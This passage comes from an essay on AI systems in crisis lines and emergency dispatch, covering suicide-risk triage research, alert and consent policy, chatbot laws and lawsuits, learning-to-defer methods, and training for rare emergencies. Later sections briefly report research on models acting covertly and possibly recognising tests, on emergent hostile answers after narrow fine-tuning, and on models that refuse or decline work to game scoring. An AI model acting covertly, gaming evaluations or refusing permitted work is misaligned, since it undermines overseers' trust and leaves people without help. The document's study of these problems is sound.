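*Recognizing risk.* None of his words is alarming on its own, and he may only mean that his deadline expires at midnight. A filter that looks for words such as "suicide" would miss the message. The chatbot has to connect the remark with the hour, the lost home and the stopped payment. A modest suspicion is enough for it to act, because its next step is only to ask a question.

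*Asking directly.* The chatbot should ask whether he is thinking about killing himself. A 2014 review by Tommaso Dazzi and colleagues found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people whom researchers had asked, though people often avoid the question for fear of planting the idea. If he says yes, the chatbot needs to find out whether the risk is imminent. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* counts a texter as at imminent risk if they have thoughts of suicide, a specific plan, access to the means, and a timeframe of 24 hours or less. His first message already suggests the timeframe.

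The chatbot should stay engaged and keep its replies short and focused on the next few hours. It can ask him to put distance between himself and anything he might use to harm himself, and ask what got him through earlier nights. It must not give information about methods, whatever reason he offers, and it shouldn't agree that his situation is hopeless. It can say truthfully that people can challenge a stopped payment and that the letter can wait until morning.

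*Offering a human.* Asking "Would you call 988 with me now?" is better than showing the number at the bottom of the screen. A Police1 article by a former dispatcher suggests a single button for the call and a chatbot that stays on the screen during it, with reminders of what to say. If he can't face speaking, he can text. If he refuses both, the chatbot can ask about his sister, since he is staying with her and she may be in the next room.

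*Acting if the person stops replying.* A counselor who loses contact with someone at imminent risk can call emergency services. A typical chatbot produces text only when a message arrives, so it does nothing when the person goes silent unless its developer has built a timer. Silence is also hard to interpret, because the person may have fallen asleep, called 988 or harmed themselves. The chatbot should therefore ask early on whom it may contact if they lose touch. Without an answer, it will usually just wait.

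### Fifteen chatbots and 112 psychiatric cases

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots judge such danger. Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a condition and a danger, such as depression with self-neglect. An AI model wrote a case for each combination at each of four levels of urgency, 112 in all, and a psychiatrist checked every one. Another model turned each case into a message from the patient or from someone close to them. Each of the 15 chatbots then read each message and chose a level of urgency. The table shows the chatbots' combined results.

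| True urgency | Correct | Rated too urgent | Rated not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 46% | 54% | not possible |
| Assessment within a week | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Assessment within 24 to 48 hours | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Immediate assessment | 94% | not possible | 6% |

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The plausible range is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the chatbots were all tested on the same 28 emergencies. Among cases that at least 75% of clinicians rated as emergencies, the chatbots missed 8.1%. In many of the misses, the chatbot identified severe deterioration but assigned a lower level of urgency because there was no active suicidal intent or violence. It had learned the standard warning signs and gave too little weight to other forms of danger, a failure one would expect on unusual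 cases.

The confidence ratings were almost useless. Of the 1,665 available, 95.6% were high, including those for all 23 missed emergencies. A service that handed over only the cases where the chatbot expressed doubt would have caught none of those 23.

Over-triage accounted for 97% of errors, and the chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to overstate urgency the most. The chatbots were better at ranking cases by urgency than at choosing a level. Adjusting each chatbot's labels using one set of messages improved accuracy on new messages about the same cases without increasing the number of missed emergencies. This suggests that much of the problem is where the thresholds are set, which a service can change. People also find the middle levels hard. Two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time, and less often on the middle levels than on the extremes.

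Three of the authors work for Microsoft, one of them as a contractor, and the company paid for the clinicians' ratings. None of the 15 chatbots was Microsoft's. Developers have since released stronger models, but newer versions in the study were not consistently better than older ones at recognizing emergencies.

The test covers only part of the first step in the man's exchange. Each chatbot received one message, typically about 560 words long, that contained every relevant fact. Few people in crisis write like that. The man wrote a single ambiguous sentence, and the chatbot could learn the rest only by asking. Weilnhammer and colleagues did not test whether chatbots notice that a fact is missing, ask useful questions, or change their assessment when someone gets worse. They cite a separate test on medical emergencies, in which the clinical chatbot OpenEvidence under-triaged 25% of cases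 when it had only symptoms and none when it also had objective clinical data. Psychiatric cases seldom come with such data, so the miss rate in real conversations may be higher than the test's 5.5%.

A test that uses a single message also cannot show whether a chatbot's judgment weakens over hours of conversation, or what happens when the person stops replying. The researchers tested the underlying models, not the consumer products, which may have extra safeguards. A better test would use simulated people who reveal the danger gradually, deny it when first asked, and sometimes stop answering.

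### Alerting somebody else

Over-triage does little harm when it only leads to a question, but it does more when it sends police to someone's home. In the study, whenever a 24-to-48-hour case was rated too urgent, it was rated an emergency. If 24-to-48-hour cases and true emergencies were equally common, about a third of the emergency ratings in the two groups would be wrong. The share could easily be higher among real users, since less urgent distress is much more common than emergencies.

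General chatbots have no connection to 911, according to Police1, and even one that could place a call would face several obstacles. Dispatchers need a precise location, but a chat service may have only an IP address that points to a hotel or the wrong city. The call has to reach the right local center among thousands. The dispatcher needs a way to call back, and the account may have no phone number. Software that mistakes song lyrics or a dark joke for a suicide note could send officers to a stranger's home, and malicious users could cause this deliberately.

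Police who arrive quickly can save a life, but sending them also carries a risk. In *The Washington Post*'s database of fatal US police shootings, about one in five of those killed had shown signs of mental illness. Some areas can send a mobile crisis team of mental health workers instead.

The Police1 article proposes arrangements that depend on consent. A user could set up a safety profile in advance, with an address, phone number and emergency contacts, for a chatbot to use with permission. The chatbot could connect the person to a crisis counselor, who would decide whether to call 911. Software could also send dispatch centers a standard electronic alert, which a supervisor would assess before treating it as a call. The counselor option looks the most practical because it leaves the decision to somebody who can talk to the person, but it would need many more counselors. If one in ten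 of the million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate accepted a transfer, the transfers would nearly match 988's weekly volume.

Developers' first step has been to alert friends and relatives. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, launched in May, that lets an adult user name one other adult as a contact, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start that conversation. Trained staff then review the case. If they agree the risk is serious, the contact gets a short message that mentions self-harm and asks them to check in with the user, but includes none of the chat.

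This design is careful because it asks for consent while the user is well, involves a human in the decision and reveals little. But people with nobody to name can't use it, and they may be the ones who most need it. OpenAI aims to finish reviews in under an hour, which is reasonable for someone whose mood has been sinking for days but may be too slow for someone who intends to act tonight. Unlike sending an ambulance that can be recalled, sending the message isn't provisional, because it can't be taken back if the reviewers were wrong.

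### What therapists have to do

People who want chatbots to alert others often cite the therapist's duty to warn. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must take reasonable care to protect that person. Warning the victim or telling the police may be enough. Other states have since adopted versions of the rule, and some permit a warning without requiring one.

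That duty protects other people from the patient. Two years later, in *Bellah v. Greenson*, a California appeals court declined to extend it to suicide, in a case brought by parents whose daughter had died. The court reasoned that confidentiality outweighs disclosure when the only danger is to the patient. A therapist still owes a suicidal patient competent care, which can include arranging a hospital stay, and privacy law generally allows disclosure to prevent a serious and imminent threat. The law therefore gives therapists discretion, and they use it with patients they have met and can see again.

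A chatbot fits this model poorly. It has no license, it often lacks the user's name, and the user may be writing a novel. But the company that runs it can have months of conversations, more than many therapists ever hear. A company that makes strong claims about its ability to detect danger will also find it harder to argue that it had no reason to act.

### Intervening without consent

The case for overriding a refusal of help is that suicidal crises are often short and death is permanent. In 1978 Richard Seiden published a follow-up of 515 people whom others had stopped from attempting suicide at one site. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, in many cases decades later. Someone who refuses help during a crisis may therefore be refusing something they would later have wanted. Respecting an adult's choices normally assumes that the adult can weigh them, and acute despair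 can take that ability away for a few hours.

Opponents reply that an unwanted intervention can bring police, forced hospitalization, a large bill or the loss of a job, and that people will stop confiding in any service that might do this. Human crisis lines disagree about whether to intervene without consent. 988 lets counselors call emergency services without the caller's consent as a last resort, and federal officials have said that under 2% of calls involve those services. Trans Lifeline, a peer support line for transgender people, refuses to call emergency services without consent, largely because of how police have treated its callers.

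The disagreement depends partly on how many people would stop confiding in a chatbot if they knew it could send alerts, and nobody knows that number well. Suppose conversation alone prevents 100 suicide attempts for every 1,000 people in danger who confide, and conversation with alerts prevents 150. If those who stop confiding get no help, alerts prevent more attempts overall only if fewer than a third of people stop. Keeping the alerts secret would avoid that loss only until the first users found out because someone came to their door.

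I think this favors a narrow power to override. The service should use it only if a human has reviewed the conversation, the person meets something like Crisis Text Line's definition of imminent risk, and they have refused or been unable to agree on any safer plan. Even then, a crisis team or a relative is usually a better first choice than the police. The service should tell users about the policy before they confide anything.

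### What the law requires when a user is at risk

Most American statutes require little more than a referral. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. Under the protocol, operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Operators must publish the protocol, and people injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

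From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they issued. Like Seattle's count of diverted 911 callers, that figure has a weakness, since it shows how often people saw a phone number but not whether anyone answered. The law also excludes bots used only for customer service, so it probably wouldn't cover a benefits office's assistant, even though someone who has just lost food aid might well mention suicide there first.

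New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* reports that similar laws take effect in Oregon and Washington on January 1, 2027. Washington's law lets either software or a human respond, and also requires reasonable measures against content that encourages self-harm or describes how to commit it (Mayer Brown, 2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* reports that about a dozen states had passed companion chatbot laws by mid-2026.

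California went further for children in September 2026 with Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm by a minor, its operator must alert the parents, and companies can be liable for failing to act. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) also describes time limits and mandatory safety plans. OpenAI supported the law. Consent is a weaker objection here because parents already make medical decisions for their children. But an alert could make things worse for children who are in danger because of a parent.

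China requires alerts for adults as well. Its rules for AI companions took effect on July 15, 2026. When a provider detects a threat to life, such as suicidal intent, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Users must provide this contact information when they register. Fines for violations that endanger life and cause harm are capped at about $30,000, which is small for a large company, but regulators can also order a service to stop.

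An earlier draft of China's rules required a human to take over the conversation whenever a user clearly raised self-harm. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger suddenly appearing in a chat the user thought was private could make matters worse (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A chatbot can reduce that shock by asking the user first and introducing the counselor, though this delays the handover by a minute or so.

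### The lawsuits

Families have also asked courts to decide questions that the statutes leave open. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old Florida boy who died in 2024, sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case ended without a verdict on what duties chatbot companies have to suicidal users.

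A Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, and it is difficult to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide because many other things in the person's life may have contributed.

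The suits could affect what developers are willing to promise. A company that announces monitoring and human review exposes itself to the argument that succeeded against the city in the Norg case, so a cautious lawyer might advise it not to look for danger at all. Adam's Law weakens that incentive for users under 18 by also making companies liable for failing to act, but an adult at risk in California still has a right to little more than a referral.

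## Training for rare emergencies

A service can add fixed questions, time limits and human reviewers to a finished model. It can also train the model to recognize when it needs help, and train staff to handle the calls the model passes on. Both kinds of training normally rely on examples, and there are very few from rare emergencies.

### Learning to defer

*Learning to defer* means training a model together with a rule that decides which cases go to a human. Developers need a record of past cases that shows, for each one, what came in (x), the right answer (y) and the answer a human expert gave (m). The model, h, predicts the answer, and the routing rule decides whether the model or the human has the final word. In the simplest version, a case costs 1 if whoever decided it was wrong, and 0 otherwise:

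loss = [model decides] × [h(x) ≠ y] + [human decides] × [m ≠ y]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Some versions, including the one Pugnana and colleagues start from, add a penalty for each handover to account for the human's time.

The average loss is lowest when each case goes to whoever is more likely to get it right. If the model is right about 70% of chest-pain calls and dispatchers are right about 90%, those calls should go to dispatchers. Training the model together with the rule that assigns cases also lets a small model give up accuracy on the cases that humans will take and improve on the rest.

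This loss is awkward to train on because it jumps between 0 and 1, while training works by small adjustments. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues replaced it with a smooth loss that weights the model's error by 1 − s and the human's error by s, where s is a number between 0 and 1 produced by the routing rule. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag added "hand over" to the list of answers the model can give. Their training raises the probability of the right answer on every case, and of "hand over" whenever the human was right. They proved that with enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best possible routing rule.

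A dispatch center may have a nurse and a chemical-spill specialist as well as its call-takers. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that adding experts by giving each one a separate place on the model's list can make the model's own predictions worse. The paper's remedy, PiCCE, rewards only one of the experts who were right on each case.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem to the shared list of probabilities. These must add up to 1, so raising one expert's score lowers everyone else's. On a standard set of small photographs, the extended method's accuracy fell from 81.5% with 8 simulated experts to 71.2% with 32, although the model alone was about 91% accurate. PiCCE reached about 86%, but it lowers the score of every correct expert except the current favorite. In a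 synthetic test with a rare specialist, it never chose the specialist when other experts were also right. The paper's own method estimates each expert's chance of being right separately. It chose the specialist 99.4% of the time in that test and was about 92% accurate on the photographs, however many experts there were.

Choosing a specialist gains nothing by itself when a generalist would also have been right. But if cases that both can handle keep lowering the specialist's score, the system may also stop sending her the cases that only she can handle, which matter most in an emergency like the ventilator failure.

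All of these methods assume that future cases will resemble the records. Montreuil and colleagues acknowledge this limit: their analysis compares routing rules "under a fixed deployment distribution" with every expert's answer on record, and they note that changes in experts' behavior or availability would need a different model. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) leaves out-of-distribution cases and previously unseen experts to future work.

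The assumption matters because novel emergencies hardly affect an average. In the example of a million calls with 100 novel emergencies, getting all 100 wrong would raise the average loss by only 0.0001. Developers can weight emergencies more heavily, but only the ones in their records.

A system trained on these records can also learn the wrong lesson. When Grenfell Tower in London caught fire in June 2017, control-room staff told callers to stay in their apartments, which was standard advice for British tower blocks because a fire normally stays in the apartment where it starts. At Grenfell, flammable cladding carried the fire up the outside of the building, and 72 people died. A public inquiry concluded in 2019 that commanders should have ordered an evacuation roughly an hour before they dropped the advice. A routing rule trained on earlier tower-block fires would have learned that "stay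 put" was nearly always right, whether it came from software or staff, and nothing in its training data would have led it to send those calls to anyone else.

### Experts who are busy or absent

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that experts are always available. That assumption "rarely holds in practice," according to the paper, since clinicians work shifts and become less accurate when tired. The paper's method treats the list of available experts as part of each case and keeps learning after deployment. It gets feedback only on whether the option it chose was right, so it sometimes picks an option at random to learn about the others. Random choices are acceptable when sorting pictures, but a 911 center could hardly justify one in a cardiac arrest.

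Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add a queue of cases waiting for experts. Their system decides whether to hand over a case based on the language model's confidence in its answer and the length of the queue. It hands the case over when the expected harm from a wrong answer exceeds the harm from making the queue one case longer, including the delay to later cases. As the queue grows, the system therefore keeps more of the model's answers instead of sending them for review.

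The system also has to learn how reliable each level of confidence is, and it gets feedback only on cases it hands over. After a lucky early run, it could trust a level too much, stop sending those cases for review, and never discover the error. To prevent this, it assumes that each level is as unreliable as the evidence so far reasonably allows. A new system therefore hands over many cases at first and handles more on its own as feedback shows which levels are reliable. This would be a sensible way to introduce an assistant on a public phone line.

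However, this method would probably not have caught the blackout call. Its decisions depend on the confidence level and the queue, not on the content of the case. If calls with 98% confidence have nearly always been routine, it will keep a call that scores 98% for "power cut" whatever the caller has said. It also assumes that experts are always right and that waiting is equally harmful in every case, although it mainly harms people in danger.

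### The mathematics of asking for help

In an average, a fatal mistake also counts as one error among many. Most learning theory lets a system learn by trial and error, which works only if it can recover from every mistake. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead aim to avoid catastrophes, which they define as harms that nobody can repair.

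At each step the system, called the agent, sees a case and either acts or asks a *mentor*, a supervisor who shows what they would do. Let μₜ be the chance that the action at step t avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product over all T steps:

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

This product is the agent's chance of getting through the whole period safely, and small risks at each step lower it much more than they would lower an average. An agent that is 99.99% safe at every step has only about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. To have a 90% chance of surviving a million steps, it can take a risk of only about one in ten million at each. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of getting through safely minus the agent's own.

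The first result is that if the agent asks the mentor less and less often, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case. This means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though a perfectly safe mentor is available. The proof divides the possible cases into many sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer about another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million decisions, and the agent has asked about only a few sections. It has to guess in the rest, and half of its guesses are wrong. In one version of the construction, each wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million decisions still falls to about 4 in a million.

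The second result is positive but needs two conditions. One is that the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known family of policies, simple enough that an ordinary algorithm could learn it if no mistake were fatal. The other is *local generalization*, which means that what the mentor did in one case is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, the safety lost by copying the mentor's action from case x′ to case x is at most L times the distance between the two cases, for some fixed number L. The agent then works like this:

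1. It keeps a weighted list of policies the mentor might be following, and uses one of them to propose an action.
2. It looks for the most similar earlier case in which the mentor chose that action. If even that case is too different, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor does.
3. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
4. It also asks at random from time to time, and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers.

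As the number of steps grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks its mentor for help go to zero, so the agent eventually becomes nearly as safe as the mentor.

That agent only has to avoid catastrophe. A sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), covers agents that must also do useful work in a world where some choices are permanent. In its example, an agent has two untried actions, one leading to "Heaven" forever and the other to "Hell," and cannot tell which is which without help. The sequel compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same place, whereas many earlier guarantees would count an agent in Hell as successful if it did as well as possible there. Under similar conditions, the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking for help both go to zero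 over time.

The guarantees are far too weak to use for planning. If ten numbers describe each case, the part of the sequel's bound that depends on the number of steps allows the agent to ask for help on about 53% of a million calls. Bringing that down to 1% would take 10⁴⁴ calls. These are worst-case limits, so a real system might do much better, but Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

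### What a new emergency does to the theory

In these models the mentor answers at once, which Waymo's remote assistants could not do in the San Francisco blackout. The sequel acknowledges that a mentor may be unavailable and leaves that problem for later work. *When to ASK* (2026) describes one possible substitute, a language model that the agent consults when its situation is unfamiliar. This avoids the wait for a busy human, but the model's advice may be wrong.

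The theory also measures success against the mentor. If the mentor would have failed too, the AI can have zero regret and still fail the caller. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no nearly always safe mentor exists for some application, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether." That is good advice for a company considering a new product, but a county can't close its emergency line. If it keeps AI off the line, its staff will have to handle the ventilator failure, and they have no more experience of it than the software does.

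The hardest condition to meet is that similar cases have similar answers. In the sequel's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the agent has to represent the two as very different. Likewise, an assistant that never learned to tell an oxygen machine from a refrigerator won't ask for help with the blackout call. The proof requires exact distances between cases, which Plaut and colleagues compare to requiring a perfect detector of out-of-distribution cases.

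The results still support having the AI ask a person for help when a case is very different from any that a competent person has already answered. They also show why asking less often is safe only if those answers carry over to new cases. A manager who cuts handovers each year because nothing has gone wrong yet may be assuming that the answers carry over without anyone having checked.

### Inventing emergencies

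Developers can invent examples of emergencies that have never happened, most directly by recombining familiar parts. Chen and Ma's *Real-World Design and Deployment of an Embedded GenAI-powered … System* (2026) describes a training system in Nashville that uses language models to play callers over an ordinary phone. Trainers choose from 57 types of incident and 100 caller profiles, which gives 5,700 combinations before they add circumstances such as severe weather. The system trains people, but similar simulated callers could ring an AI assistant thousands of times a day without putting anyone at risk.

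Recombining parts of emergencies is a good way to produce rare ones, but it works much less well for unprecedented ones because someone has to supply the parts. Developers can go further by describing a pattern in general terms, such as "a device that keeps someone alive has stopped for a reason nobody on the call understands," and having a language model vary the device, the cause and when the caller mentions it. Experienced dispatchers then need to decide which responses are acceptable, since a model that writes both the emergency and the answer may overlook the same thing in both.

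Transcripts of past disasters contain details that no designer would think of, but trainers read them knowing how events turned out. "Stay put" was the standard advice when the first Grenfell call came in, and it became wrong as people on more floors reported smoke. If a trainer marks the advice as wrong throughout, the model may learn to advise evacuation in every tower block fire. It is better to split the transcript into short stretches and ask at each one what a good call-taker could have known by then. The model can then learn which new reports should have changed the advice.

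Training should also penalize both needless refusal and reckless action. An assistant penalized only for harmful advice can get a perfect score by refusing everyone, and one penalized only for missed emergencies can get a perfect score by sending everyone an ambulance. One remedy is to train on pairs of calls that differ in a single fact, such as whether "my husband's machine has stopped" refers to an oxygen concentrator or a treadmill. The assistant gets credit only if it handles both calls correctly.

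The scoring should also distinguish a handover from a refusal. Arora and colleagues gave their model partial credit for declining mathematics problems, and it declined most of them. On an emergency line, "I cannot help with that" should score about as badly as a wrong answer. A handover should score well when a simulated dispatcher is free and worse as the queue grows, so that the assistant practices for both busy and quiet nights.

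Training a model on many emergencies makes it overestimate how common they are. Suppose half of the training calls are emergencies but only 1% of real calls are. The odds the model gives for an emergency are then 99 times too high. A call it rates at 90% really has a probability of about 8%, and one it rates at 40% has a probability of about 0.7%. With the illustrative costs used earlier and no human available, the first call still justifies an ambulance and the second doesn't. Developers can easily correct for this when they know the real rate, but nobody knows the real rate of an unprecedented emergency.

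### Whether the training carries over

Practice on invented cases is useful only if it improves responses to cases that weren't in the practice set. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) tested this in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores. Agents trained on four types of task were tested on two others, cooling an object and finding two objects. With ordinary reinforcement learning, they had success rates of 68% to 96% on the familiar types, but only 58.1% on cooling an object and 36.0% on finding two. *Meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent to get better at adapting, raised the rates on the new types to 81.0% and 50.2%.

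That is a large improvement, although the better agent still failed about half the time on one of the new tasks. This kind of training usually teaches an agent to learn from earlier attempts at the same task, but the agent gets only one attempt when a caller's husband is short of oxygen. A service could probably use the training more safely to work out the problem, by asking another question when the first answer makes no sense, than to try different instructions.

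*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) used the same game but changed the rooms. Its agent succeeded almost as often in unfamiliar rooms as in familiar ones. An agent trained with a competing method did noticeably worse in the unfamiliar ones, so the gap between the two agents roughly doubled to about 12 percentage points, or about 15 of the 128 test games. When the paper's agent failed, it had usually kept exploring instead of repeating itself. A phone assistant is likely to fail by repeating itself, for example by asking for the caller's address a third time when she is trying to say that the building is on fire.

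These experiments show that the training method affects how well an agent copes with something new, but not how well any system would handle an unprecedented emergency. A new room in a game is much closer to a rare emergency than to an unprecedented one, because the rules of the game stay the same. The Nashville project doesn't provide this evidence either, since Chen and Ma report no test on emergencies outside the center's protocols. A developer could begin to gather it by excluding a whole family of invented emergencies from training, such as every one caused by a software fault, and then testing the assistant on that family.

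### Detailed rules or stated principles

Detailed rules work very well for situations that somebody has foreseen. The Nashville system checks trainees against 1,651 requirements from the center's protocols, such as asking for the address within the first three turns of the conversation. Its designers wrote the requirements as formal logic, so a language model answers only small questions, such as whether the call-taker asked for the address, and the logic combines the answers. On 1,244 real calls, this method agreed with experts' assessments 94.3% to 95.9% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the best alternative, in which GPT-4o judged the whole call. Current models would probably narrow that gap, but the formal rules also let a supervisor trace every judgment to a particular requirement.

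The same precision becomes a problem when the protocol is wrong for the situation. A Grenfell call-taker who told a family to leave would have scored lower on a checklist based on "stay put", and a model trained to satisfy that checklist would learn to avoid telling families to leave.

Training on principles means teaching a model the reasons for its rules, in the hope that it will apply those reasons to new cases. In 2023, Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models could learn a good deal from a single broad principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity," but that more detailed lists of principles gave better control over particular harms.

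Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior elsewhere. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and the model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. The effect largely disappeared when the requests in the training examples said the code was for a security class, even though the code was just as flawed. The apparent reason for a behavior therefore affected what the model learned from it.

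Anthropic's constitution gives a similar reason for preferring principles. If a model learns to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that doesn't help the person, it might learn a broader habit of putting its own protection first. If that is right, training a benefits assistant to answer every mention of despair with a hotline number could make it more evasive in other emergencies. The idea is plausible, but neither Betley's experiment nor the constitution tests it on a public service.

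In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models to reason about a short set of principles against acting covertly, then ran them through 26 evaluations unlike the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Part of the drop may have occurred because the models more often recognized that they were being tested. The study had no comparison group trained on detailed rules, and it is easier to specify what a model must not do than what help is right for a stranger.

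The evidence supports giving an assistant both detailed rules and a few general principles. It should follow the rules where a protocol exists and fits, and otherwise fall back on the principles, such as protecting the person first. It also needs a rule for when to switch, because a model that can override any protocol using its own reasoning will sometimes do so on a routine call. It would be reasonable to switch when what callers report contradicts the protocol, and the assistant's first step should then be to alert a supervisor.

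### Practice for the call-takers

People also need practice with rare emergencies, and dispatch centers struggle to provide it. According to Chen and Ma, staffing shortages exceed 25% in many centers, and new call-takers need up to 720 hours of one-on-one instruction from an experienced colleague. Supervisors review fewer than 10% of calls.

Over six months, 190 people in Nashville completed 1,120 sessions with the AI callers. After each session, the system lists what the trainee did well and what they missed. Trainers wanted more types of caller, whereas the designers had expected to need more types of incident. A heart attack reported by a calm English speaker is a very different exercise from one reported by somebody panicking in a second language. One trainer said that human role-players could not keep up such performances over dozens of calls.

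Scores fell by 6.7 percentage points for each added unit of difficulty. Trainees blamed the system more often in harder sessions, but reviewers found that 28% of the reported errors were the trainees' own. One trainee believed the system had wrongly withheld credit for an address, but had asked for the address without verifying it. Reviewers did not attribute most of the reports to the trainees, so the center needs people to check the system's judgments. After the designers added praise for correct steps, the share of users who finished the hardest sessions rose from 76% to 89%.

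These results show that staff will use such a system and that its harder calls are in fact harder. They don't show that anyone handles live calls better, because the study had no comparison group and did not track trainees on real calls. The study's measure of difficulty also includes required steps, the departments involved and the caller's characteristics. A call with a complete protocol can therefore score as very difficult, while the ventilator failure, which has no protocol, might score as easy.

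### How skills fade

AI that takes over routine work can weaken the skills that staff need when the AI fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation." Operators have to step in when the situation is abnormal, after long periods with little practice.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centers that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centers introduced it. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. Other changes at the centers could explain part of the drop, but it is large for a period of a few months.

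In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognizing that an instrument had failed. The equivalent danger in a dispatch center is that call-takers will still type quickly and speak calmly but become slower to notice when something about a call doesn't fit.

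New staff also learn from non-emergency calls how to calm an angry caller or get an address from a confused one. If software answers most of these calls, the remaining calls will be harder on average, and new staff will be less prepared for them. A center can have staff answer some routine calls, which gives up part of the saving, or replace the lost practice with simulated calls.

### Drills that surprise people

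In 2013 Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies such as a stall or an engine failure during takeoff. The pilots responded well when the emergency appeared in the form they knew from training, but more slowly and much less consistently when it appeared unexpectedly. They had partly learned to expect the exercise. A dispatch center that runs the same cardiac-arrest drill every spring should expect a similar result.

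In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested a remedy by having two groups of pilots practice dealing with control problems in a simulator. One group's exercises were predictable, while the other's varied and came without warning. The second group did better in a later surprise test that required pilots to apply what they had learned to a new situation. This test comes closer than the household game to measuring the ability that a novel emergency demands. But the study was small and used a simulator, and the new situation was related to the ones the pilots had practiced.

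Since 2019, US airlines have had to use simulators to train pilots to recover from full stalls and other upsets. Dispatch centers could use the same method without the expensive equipment, because call-takers need only a telephone and a screen to practice. Some practice calls should have no matching protocol. In others, the AI assistant should give wrong advice or stop working halfway through. Many should be ordinary, so that staff don't learn to treat every odd remark in a drill as a clue.

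Other drills have to involve several organizations. For the ventilator failure, a center could have ten simulated callers ring different call-takers within half an hour, each describing the same make of machine in different words. Somebody would have to notice the pattern, reach the manufacturer's night line, tell the ambulance crews and change the assistant's instructions. Each handover could fail even if everyone did their own job well. The center might learn from a drill that nobody on the night shift has permission to change the instructions.

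The Grenfell inquiry found that the London Fire Brigade had not trained its control-room staff to handle many simultaneous calls from trapped residents, or taught them when to tell a caller to leave. Staff also assumed that crews would always reach callers. The brigade should have learned the danger of that assumption from a fire at another London block, Lakanal House, where six people died in 2009. A drill based on that fire could have given call-takers practice at telling someone that nobody was coming and that they should try to get out.

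## Auditing readiness for events that have hardly ever happened

The aim of this training is *readiness*, the likelihood that a system and the people around it will respond acceptably to an emergency the system has never handled. A county that has paid for drills and simulated callers will want to know whether its service is ready, but its own records contain far too few rare emergencies to show this.

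### What a clean record proves

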